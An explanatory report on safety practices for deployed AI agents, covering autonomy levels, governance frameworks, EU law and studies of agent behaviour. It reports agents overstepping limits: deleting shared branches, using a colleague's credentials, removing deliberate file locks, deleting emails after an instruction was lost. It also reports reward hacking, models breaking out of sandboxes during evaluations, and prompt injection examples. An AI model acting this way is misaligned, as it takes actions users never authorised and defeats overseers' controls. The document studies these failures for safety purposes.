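# Safety practices for deployed AI agents: limiting goals, keeping human oversight, and where organisations underestimate risk

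## What is a deployed AI agent, and what can go wrong when it acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with limited step-by-step direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question with text, an agent can run a program, edit a file, fill in a web form or send an email, then use the result to choose the next step. Companies sell agents that write software, browse the web, answer customers and move records between business systems. A deployed agent does this work for real users, often with access to their files, accounts and live systems.

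Safety practices for these agents cover the goals they pursue, what their access lets them do, how people or other software check them, and whether they report their own work accurately. Much of the public data comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, and mostly concerns its own products.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses a working test rather than choosing among the existing definitions. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls without help, change things on a computer, pursue broad goals and cope with vague instructions. A tool call is one action through software, such as running a command or sending a message. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), published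 by OpenAI in December 2023, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. The degree rises with the difficulty of a system's goals, the complexity of its surroundings, and its ability to adapt and work unsupervised.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, and this is the most useful distinction for safety. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out some of them. In an agent, the model picks the steps as it goes, so nobody can read the full list of actions beforehand.

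### The action loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. The harness carries out any requested call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

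Suppose a shop's discount codes have stopped working. An employee asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault in a test copy of the shop's website, which contains no real customers or orders. The steps below follow an example in Anthropic's product documentation, *How Claude Code works*.

1. The employee writes the request. They can rule things out now ("leave the payment code alone") or ask for a plan first. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent proposes changes without editing the source files.
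2. The model requests a run of the site's automated tests. In Claude Code's manual mode the harness first shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse this one action. The tests run, and one of them fails.
3. The model searches for the code that handles discounts and reads it. Reading changes nothing, so the harness does not ask.
4. The model requests an edit to the faulty file. In manual mode this brings up another approval prompt.
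5. The model requests the tests again. If they still fail, it goes back to the files. The employee can stop the agent with a key press at any point, or type a correction, which reaches the model once the current tool calls finish.
6. The model writes a closing message to report the fix. The employee can read the edits and try the test site before anyone copies the change to the live one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted only about 45 seconds, so a person who wants to interrupt the agent has to be watching. Approval prompts do not require a quick reaction, because after the model requests an action, the harness waits for the person's answer before executing it.

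The prompt keeps growing as the loop runs, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Near that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from the start, such as the warning about the payment code. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. The loop itself also does not ensure that the agent's closing message matches its work. The model writes that message separately from the code it changes, which, as Bolin points out, is often a coding agent's main output.

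### Who controls what

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write an agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing any one of the four gives a different system, which needs its own assessment. The agent that safely repaired the test site is a different system when it works on the live one, even if the model is identical.

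Different parties control these parts. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three:

- The developer trains the model, and so sets its abilities and general behaviour.
- The deployer builds or runs the system around the model. It writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and provides the interface.
- The user starts the agent and gives it a particular goal, and is often best placed to watch it work.

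An organisation can hold several of these roles or share one with others. At the shop, the company that sells the coding agent is the developer. It also shares the deployer's role with the shop's IT department, which decides which machines and accounts the agent can reach. The employee is the user. Shoppers hold none of these roles, though a bad change to the live site would affect them first. Zhu and Cai argue that people in this position need their own ways to receive notice, object and obtain a remedy.

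Blame is hard to assign when several parties share control of an agent. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who lives outside Japan asking an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, and the user could have kept purchasing authority to themselves. The airline could also have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

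### Five levels of autonomy

How much the user does is a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | The research request at this level | Example, as of June 2025 |
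|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when the user asks | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data | OpenAI's Operator, despite its name |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which literature to explore more deeply | Gemini Deep Research |
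| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions | The agent asks for a database password and confirms the report's format | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and press an off switch | The agent delivers a finished report without asking anything | The AI Scientist, a research system |

Claude Code supports the claim that autonomy is a choice separate from capability. Its users can press a keyboard shortcut to switch between approving each edit and command and letting an automatic check review most actions, while the model stays the same. Feng and colleagues write mainly about decisions by developers, but here users change the level of autonomy, sometimes within a single session. Staufer and colleagues also found that most products in their index span several levels.

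Sources disagree about whether any agent has reached the highest level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Feng and colleagues place two research systems at level 5, the top of their scale. The disagreement is largely about definitions. One scale in the compendium reserves full autonomy for a system that can do all tasks without oversight, while an agent reaches Feng's level 5 if it does its own task with no way for the user to take part.

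An agent's autonomy level describes how far a person is involved, so an organisation has to assess the stakes separately. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels as part of a method for grading risk, and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Zhu and Cai object to placing agents on any single ladder of autonomy, because it hides what the agent has permission to change, how long its task and credentials last, and whether its actions affect a resettable copy or the real world. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day unsupervised, which makes it highly autonomous and nearly harmless. An agent with a company's bank login, however, can do great damage at level 4 if its approver accepts its actions without reading them.

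### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

- An overeager action serves the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. Example: an upload to an internal drive fails, so the agent tries to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- An honest mistake comes from misjudging what an action will affect. Example: an agent deletes a database as a disposable test copy when other teams are using it.
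- Prompt injection means instructions hidden in content an agent reads, meant to turn it from its task. Example: a file in the project folder contains an order to send the site's passwords to an outside address.
- A model may pursue a goal of its own, which no user or deployer gave it. A hypothetical example: an agent doing AI safety research alters the results to protect an aim it picked up in training.

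Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the failed upload, a real case inside Anthropic that Claude Code's automatic check blocked. Such actions are hard to catch because each looks like sensible problem-solving. They differ from legitimate problem-solving because they exceed the agent's authorisation, which covers only what the user or deployer has permitted, not everything that would help reach the goal. A request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) may cover the copies on the user's own machine, but it does not clearly cover those on a server that colleagues share.

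The categories overlap. In its own incident log, Anthropic classes one deletion of shared branches as overeager, but the deletion followed from a misinterpreted instruction and could as easily count as an honest mistake. Prompt injection is more distinct because it needs an attacker. It can work because, in the loop, the harness adds whatever a tool returns to the prompt, so a stranger's web page reaches the model along with the user's request. The model then has to treat the request as an instruction and the page as information, and it can fail to do so.

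Evidence on models with goals of their own shifted during 2026. In March, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see such models in practice. In an April risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again reported no dangerous coherent goals, but it had observed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions (actions contrary to what the people in charge intend) to finish difficult tasks. In August, OpenAI described cybersecurity evaluations in which its models, under reduced safeguards, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third parties' systems.

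OpenAI identified four patterns behind that behaviour, which *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes: reward hacking (scoring well by a route the task's designers did not intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The persistence looks like a much more extreme form of overeagerness. A goal adopted from another agent is harder to classify, because it comes from neither the user nor an outside attacker. This evidence does not establish that an agent in ordinary use has held a lasting aim of its own, but it does mean that Anthropic's reassurance from March, which concerned its own models, is a poor guide to the whole field.

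### Why an action differs from a wrong answer

Staufer and colleagues contrast agents, which can cause harm directly, with chatbots, whose bad advice usually does no harm until somebody follows it. That person has a chance to notice the error first. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays a similar warning, that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage.

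Some actions can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can restore it. These copies cannot reverse changes to databases or outside services, or the release of software to a live site. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on where it runs as much as on the command itself. Deleting every order from the shop's test site takes a few minutes to fix if the shop can reload the copy. The same command on the live site may destroy the only record of what customers bought. Anthropic graded harm on a ten-point scale along similar lines, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live database at 7 and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. A backup cannot undo the leak, because outsiders have already seen the code.

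Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other outside programmers, 0.8 per cent (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. The share of requests that lead to an irreversible action could be higher, since an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request.

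Long runs bring a second difficulty, because each step builds on the ones before. If the coding agent wrongly concludes that the shop's price list is at fault, it may change the prices, then rewrite the tests to match, and finish with every test passing. Small error rates also add up quickly. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Real agents can do better, since they read the result of each step and can repair mistakes, but only when the result reveals the error, as a failed test does. If an agent emails the wrong customer, the result may show only that the email was sent.

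## What do the published safety principles ask organisations to do?

In December 2023, when companies had only recently begun to build AI agents, OpenAI published a white paper by Shavit and colleagues that proposed seven safety practices for developers, deployers and users. They presented the practices as a first outline, listed open questions for each, and hoped that society would agree on a baseline for prudent organisations to follow. Later guidance covers much of the same material in more detail, with far more on security.

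### The seven practices of 2023

1. Check that the agent suits the task. One company was building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services. It split the work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and tested each part separately. An agent can pass all those tests and still fail to chain the parts together, so the deployer should also test the whole task in conditions close to real use.
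2. Constrain the agent's actions and require approval. A large, irreversible payment should wait for a person's consent, and some actions should be off limits altogether. Deployers can also make an agent time out until somebody reviews its work. Bans can leak, however: an agent that may send email could persuade a person to take the forbidden action for it.
3. Set safe default behaviour. Users never state all their preferences, so the developer should supply obvious ones, such as not spending the user's money. The agent should prefer the least disruptive route to its goal and ask when the goal is unclear, though constant questions make it tiresome to use.
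4. Make the agent's activity legible. Users should be able to read its reasoning and a ledger of its actions. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and an agent that has to justify itself afterwards is likely to invent an explanation.
5. Monitor automatically. A second AI model can review the agent's reasoning and actions faster and more cheaply than a person can. But a hidden instruction that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor as well.
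6. Make actions attributable. Each agent could carry an identifier that leads back to its user, and a bank could demand it before a transaction. Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional in many other settings, to limit surveillance.
7. Keep the ability to interrupt. The user should always be able to stop the agent and any other agents it has started. Stopping halfway can leave a mess, for instance when an agent has invited two of the five people to a meeting. The agent should therefore prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that warns those two.

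Shavit and colleagues wrote that these practices were not enough even for the systems of 2023, and that none of them covered protecting an agent from hijackers. They also saw that competition would discourage some of the practices. A monitor that uses the same model as the agent and reads everything the agent writes may double the running cost, so a deployer can undercut its rivals by monitoring less.

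### What later documents add

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, sets out five principles for the company's own agents. They cover human control, transparency, alignment with what people want, privacy and security.

Singapore's digital minister launched a national framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed it, and the digital ministry (MDDI) calls it a world first in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), updated in June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies from some of them.

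In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry.

| | Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI) | Anthropic | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
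| Goals | Test the agent's fitness for the task; have it ask when the aim is unclear | Follow what people meant, including what they left unsaid | Give the agent a set procedure for routine work; have it restate the request first | Write narrow objectives and "do-not-do" rules; watch for goals that drift |
| Access | Put some actions off limits | Start with read-only access; let users and administrators choose connections | Give the minimum, and enforce it in software | Give the minimum, with credentials that expire |
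| Human oversight | Approval for high-stakes actions; a stop control | Approval before high-stakes decisions; freedom to stop or redirect | Approval at defined checkpoints; audits of the reviewers | Approval before high-impact actions, at points that people choose |
| Reliability of information | Show reasoning and a ledger of actions | Show plans in useful detail, so that users can check them | Test whole workflows repeatedly; distrust stated reasoning | Check important outputs against several sources and reports against logs |
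| Accountability | At least one accountable party for each uncompensated direct harm | No division of responsibility | Duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Written policies on legal accountability and ownership of risk |

The advice on goals addresses agents that interpret a request too literally or too freely. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to organise some files, and the agent deletes apparent duplicates and rebuilds the whole folder structure. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts. Among other measures, they recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. An agent has no readable setting that holds its real goal, so this comparison can only cover its instructions and stated plan. Anthropic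 acknowledges that it has no reliable measure of whether an agent's values match its users', and relies on transparency and human control in the meantime.

The newer documents are much stricter about access than the 2023 paper. IMDA and the agencies both call for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. IMDA adds that a person should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It also says that software should block forbidden tools where possible, because a model may fail to follow a written instruction not to use them.

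A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows why security specialists care about access. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and to prove it again before every privileged action.

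All four documents call for human oversight, but IMDA says the most about how to organise it. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and actions beyond any limits users set for themselves. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. IMDA also worries that reviewers will trust the system too much (automation bias) or tire of alerts, so it recommends tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. These figures need careful interpretation because a reviewer who almost never objects may be careless or may be supervising a very good agent. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

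The principles give the least guidance on whether an agent's information is true. The Safer Agentic AI guidelines cover this under the heading of epistemic reliability, which is how far people can trust an agent's beliefs, its reports of its own work and its stated confidence. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's reports with system logs and flagging any gap between its stated plans and its actions. IMDA suggests that an approval request might include a confidence score, but does not explain how a reviewer would know whether to trust the score.

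One of IMDA's case studies shows that an agent's errors can come from its source material. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a client's past answers and policy documents. In early development the agent gave wrong answers because some of those documents had expired. The company fixed this by adding version and expiry dates to the documents, so that software could filter out old ones before they reached the agent.

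IMDA divides accountability for agents within an organisation. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts should set out how responsibilities are divided with outside suppliers. If a supplier will not offer enough visibility or control, IMDA advises the organisation to limit the agent's tasks or choose another supplier.

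### Should autonomy grow with reliability?

The published principles differ most clearly on which tasks organisations should give agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

IMDA sets no such limit. It asks organisations to estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, reduce the risk, and then decide whether they can accept what remains. Some of its case studies fall well outside the agencies' limit. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Protected hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent sees only reference codes. Before each run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total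 transfer, and the hardware blocks any action outside the set limits. Under IMDA's approach, controls like these can make a high-stakes task acceptable, whereas the agencies' advice makes payroll unsuitable for an agent regardless of the controls.

Despite their differences, both positions support graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with little independence and gains more as it proves reliable. The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases and evaluating them continuously to decide when to widen or withdraw their access. They present their caution as appropriate while security practices and standards are still immature.

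Companies that give agents more autonomy over time often still set their own upper limit on it. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

- The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, including password resets. A reviewer regularly audits a sample.
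- For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- It does not touch the last 10 per cent, which includes security changes and releases to live systems.

Dayos may reconsider some of the banned actions as safeguards improve. Its grading is debatable, though, because it counts a password reset as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can reverse the theft that follows, even though the reset itself can be undone. The agencies' rule has the same weakness because it also depends on somebody grading the task correctly.

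An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of making a disastrous mistake on each action would still have about a 90 per cent chance of completing its first 1,000 actions without one (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, an organisation would need to see roughly 30,000 independent actions with no disaster. Those actions would also have to resemble the new work, because thousands of successful password resets are little evidence of how an agent would handle a release to a live system.

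The record can also go out of date. IMDA treats a change of model as a material change that may call for a full governance review, so an agent may have to earn its autonomy again after an upgrade. The agencies add that agents may behave differently under evaluation. However, an organisation that never extends an agent's duties will never collect the evidence to justify extending them, and limits like Terminal 3's work even if the agent is unreliable. A good record is therefore a reasonable basis for more autonomy where mistakes are frequent enough to be counted and easy enough to fix. Where the main danger is a rare and permanent loss, the record is weak evidence, and the organisation should rely on enforced limits or keep the agent away from the task.

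### Which duties are law?

None of the documents in the table is binding, but they may gain legal force indirectly. Shavit and colleagues hoped that an agreed baseline would shape contracts, insurance and the standard of care that courts expect.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties but never defines an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act still covers agents because they meet every part of its definition of an AI system. That definition allows for varying levels of autonomy and for outputs that influence physical or virtual environments.

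The duties that the Act attaches to an agent depend mainly on its use. Screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk uses, while a coding agent usually brings only transparency duties. If the shop with the broken discount codes were in the EU, the high-risk rules would not normally apply to its coding agent, but they would apply to an agent that ranked applicants for its sales jobs.

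Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

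These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Other laws still apply. For example, a recruitment agent handles personal data, so it falls under the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions about people.

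Article 14 is an awkward fit for agents. The power to reverse an output works well when a system ranks applicants and a recruiter then decides, but an agent might send the rejection emails itself, and those cannot be reversed. For such actions, the provider would need to put oversight first, with an approval prompt or an enforced limit. Another difficulty, according to Nannini and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) may produce agents that evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

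One objection to relying on a human overseer at all is that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Shavit and colleagues accept that this can happen, and cite Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones*, which compares the human operator to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

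A recruiter who must approve 300 of an agent's rankings in a day may not notice that the agent is marking down applicants with career breaks, because the pattern may not show in any single decision. The recruiter's name is still on every one. Article 14 offers some protection, because it obliges the provider to make effective oversight possible, and a recruiter could argue that the design never gave them a fair chance. But neither Article 14 nor the voluntary principles settle how to divide the blame between the recruiter, the employer and the provider. IMDA holds both the deploying organisation and its human overseers accountable, and the review times it recommends tracking could become evidence against a hurried employee. An employer that wants effective oversight has to give the recruiter fewer decisions, a view of the overall pattern and the authority to stop the agent. If it provides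 none of these, the responsibility should stay with the employer.

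## How can an organisation limit what an agent pursues?

An instruction to an agent can specify the goal, the means the agent may use, and when it must stop. People often state only the goal. A colleague told "book me a flight to Berlin" knows not to pay with someone else's card and to stop after buying one ticket. An agent has to infer those limits from its prompt, and it can get them wrong.

Limits also last longer than goals. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to email Sarah that they will be late and, from now on, to show them the draft before sending anything. The goal is complete after one email, but the limit still applies to the next one.

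*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the actions an agent is able to execute and those its operator has authorised. The danger lies in actions the agent can execute without authorisation. Access controls reduce the number of these actions by removing abilities, while written limits leave the agent's abilities unchanged and try to keep it from taking unauthorised actions.

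### A bounded task, part by part

A bounded task has six parts: an objective, permitted means, forbidden actions, limits on time and money, a stopping condition, and a list of events that require the agent to ask a person. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example pays £50,000 a month for cloud computing (rented servers, storage and databases). A manager gives an agent access to the cloud accounts and writes, "Cut our cloud spending by 20%." The agent has to save £10,000 a month, and the request doesn't rule out the quickest ways to do it.

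| Part of the task | Wording | Harmful shortcut it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Bring the total bill across all the shop's accounts down to £40,000 a month without slowing the live site | Moving servers to another department's account, or leaving the live site with too few |
| Permitted means | Resize or switch off test servers that the web team owns | Switching off a server that looks idle but runs the payroll once a month |
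| Forbidden actions | Never delete backups, logs or customer data; never sign or change a contract | Deleting the backups, or committing the shop to three years with one supplier for a discount |
| Time and money | Finish within five working days and spend at most £200 on new cloud services | Renting dozens of servers to compare cheaper set-ups, at a cost that swallows the savings |
| Stopping condition | Stop when the forecast bill reaches £40,000, when time or money runs out, or when no permitted saving remains, then report | Cutting further after reaching the target, or turning to other means when the permitted ones fall short |
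| Events that require asking | Ask before any change that nobody could reverse within an hour, when a server has no clear owner, and when a login fails | Guessing who owns a server, or using a colleague's password |

The stopping condition matters most when the task is harder than the manager expected. Suppose the permitted changes save only £7,000, or 14 per cent. An agent given the loose request still has to find £3,000, and the backups are an obvious place to look. An agent given the bounded request can stop at £7,000 and list the remaining options, leaving the manager to decide whether any are worth the risk.

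Limits can have loopholes. An agent could obey the ban on deleting backups but cut the time the cloud service keeps them from 90 days to one, so that the service deletes them instead. Kogan Page's *A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, an article promoting a book, sensibly advises organisations to test whether an agent could follow their instructions to the letter while defeating their purpose.

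There is good evidence that stating an agent's limits in the prompt helps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks in which they could easily do too much. In one, the agent has to tidy a folder that holds some junk and the only copy of a live system's passwords. For 76 of the tasks, the researchers wrote two prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. In Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0 to 17.1 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent.

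The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. Qu and colleagues picked those 76 tasks by hand. On a broader set that also varied the wording and the files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

People may also be poor at writing limits in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving actions one by one or letting an AI model decide. A manager who has never seen an agent delete backups to save money may not think to forbid it.

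### How a reasonable goal leads to an unauthorised act

Anthropic has published cases adapted from its internal log of agent misbehaviour. In three of them, the user had an ordinary goal and the agent filled a gap in the request by itself.

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.
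- A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to somebody else.
- An agent's login failed partway through a task. It began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials, which somebody might have issued for a different purpose.

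In each case the agent lacked a fact that it could not safely guess, such as whether the user meant the shared branches or whose credentials it had found. It would have learned this by asking the user one question.

Independent researchers have reproduced the credentials case with other companies' models. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and cut each off partway. The model under test then continued the work, while an AI model played the user and supplied the results of tool calls. Starting from real sessions makes the test more realistic than an invented scenario, so the tested model is less likely to recognise an evaluation and behave better than usual.

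In one scenario, the agent's own login fails while a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. The three tested models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. The true tendency may be higher, because in some runs the agent never came across the credential. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted code under the colleague's name. When the user objected and asked whether the agent could withdraw the submission, it used the colleague's account again to do so.

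### Treating the agent's own choices as unauthorised

Anthropic's automatic check of Claude Code's actions judges authorisation by the user's words and treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than an order.

Agents can treat a question as an order. Lim and Neo ran a set of sessions in which the user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits were trivial, such as changes to comments in the code, but when one user asked how feasible a feature would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro built it.

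Taken literally, Anthropic's rule would stop almost all work, because an agent chooses its own steps. The employee who asks it to fix the discount codes does not name the file to edit. Anthropic therefore exempts reading, editing files inside the project folder, and installing software that the project already lists. Outside these exemptions, the check sometimes blocks an action that the user would have welcomed. The agent then has to look for a safer route, and after three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the run pauses for human input. If nobody is available, the run ends. An overnight job can therefore fail because the check blocked a few harmless actions. That is reasonable when the alternative is an irreversible mistake, but hard to justify when anybody could undo the action in a minute.

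An agent can stop to ask more often and still complete as many tasks. The main experiment by Qu and colleagues covered 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs. OpenHands, a product that stops to ask whether it should continue, took out-of-scope actions in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs with the three models that were also tested in the other products. The rates for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with their approval checks off, ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, at 74.8 per cent against 69.9 to 73.5 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours OpenHands, because the researchers excluded its runs that timed out, and the products differ in more than how often they ask. Even so, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took out-of-scope actions in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, so the model does not explain the gap.

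### What agents do when they meet a barrier

Many limits in an organisation exist only as settings in its computer systems, and an agent discovers them when an action fails. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents cope with such limits. The evaluation is "policy-graded", meaning that it applies a security policy at increasing levels of strictness. It does not score agents on obedience, because the computer enforces the limits and nobody tells the agents about them.

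The researchers paired 12 models with coding harnesses and gave each pair the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done through typed commands. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

1. The agent has administrator rights, open internet access and permission to change files anywhere.
2. The agent loses its administrator rights.
3. The agent can also reach only an approved list of internet addresses, and most of the file system is read-only. The researchers derived this level from security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency.

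At the strictest level, every model succeeded less often and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21.4 per cent. Some of the drop in success was unavoidable because the strictest level made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent.

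The agents rarely gave up when they met barriers. On those 82 tasks, the share of runs that failed by stopping early barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 per cent. The researchers read 200 restricted runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two of the tasks and found that nearly all of the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a program from its source code after the system had blocked the download.

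Those workarounds were legitimate, because the test allowed any route that the system left open. The same persistence is dangerous when someone has set a barrier deliberately but the system does not fully enforce it. An error message often does not show whether the agent has hit a fault or a prohibition. Lim and Neo tested this with a file that the agent needed to edit but that the computer had marked read-only. The three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to make the file writable, but the computer blocked the change. The model then found a second lock, correctly identified it as deliberate, removed both and carried on without asking the user.

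An organisation that sets a bounded task should therefore name the barriers the agent is likely to meet and tell it to ask when it reaches one. The limits on time and money are a backstop, since an agent that meets an unexpected barrier may otherwise keep using both to look for a way around it.

### How limits get lost

Even a well-written limit works only while the agent can read it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue had to run to her computer to stop it, although the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her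 emails*, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (the summarising of a long conversation), and the summary left out her instruction.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation in 100 sessions with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

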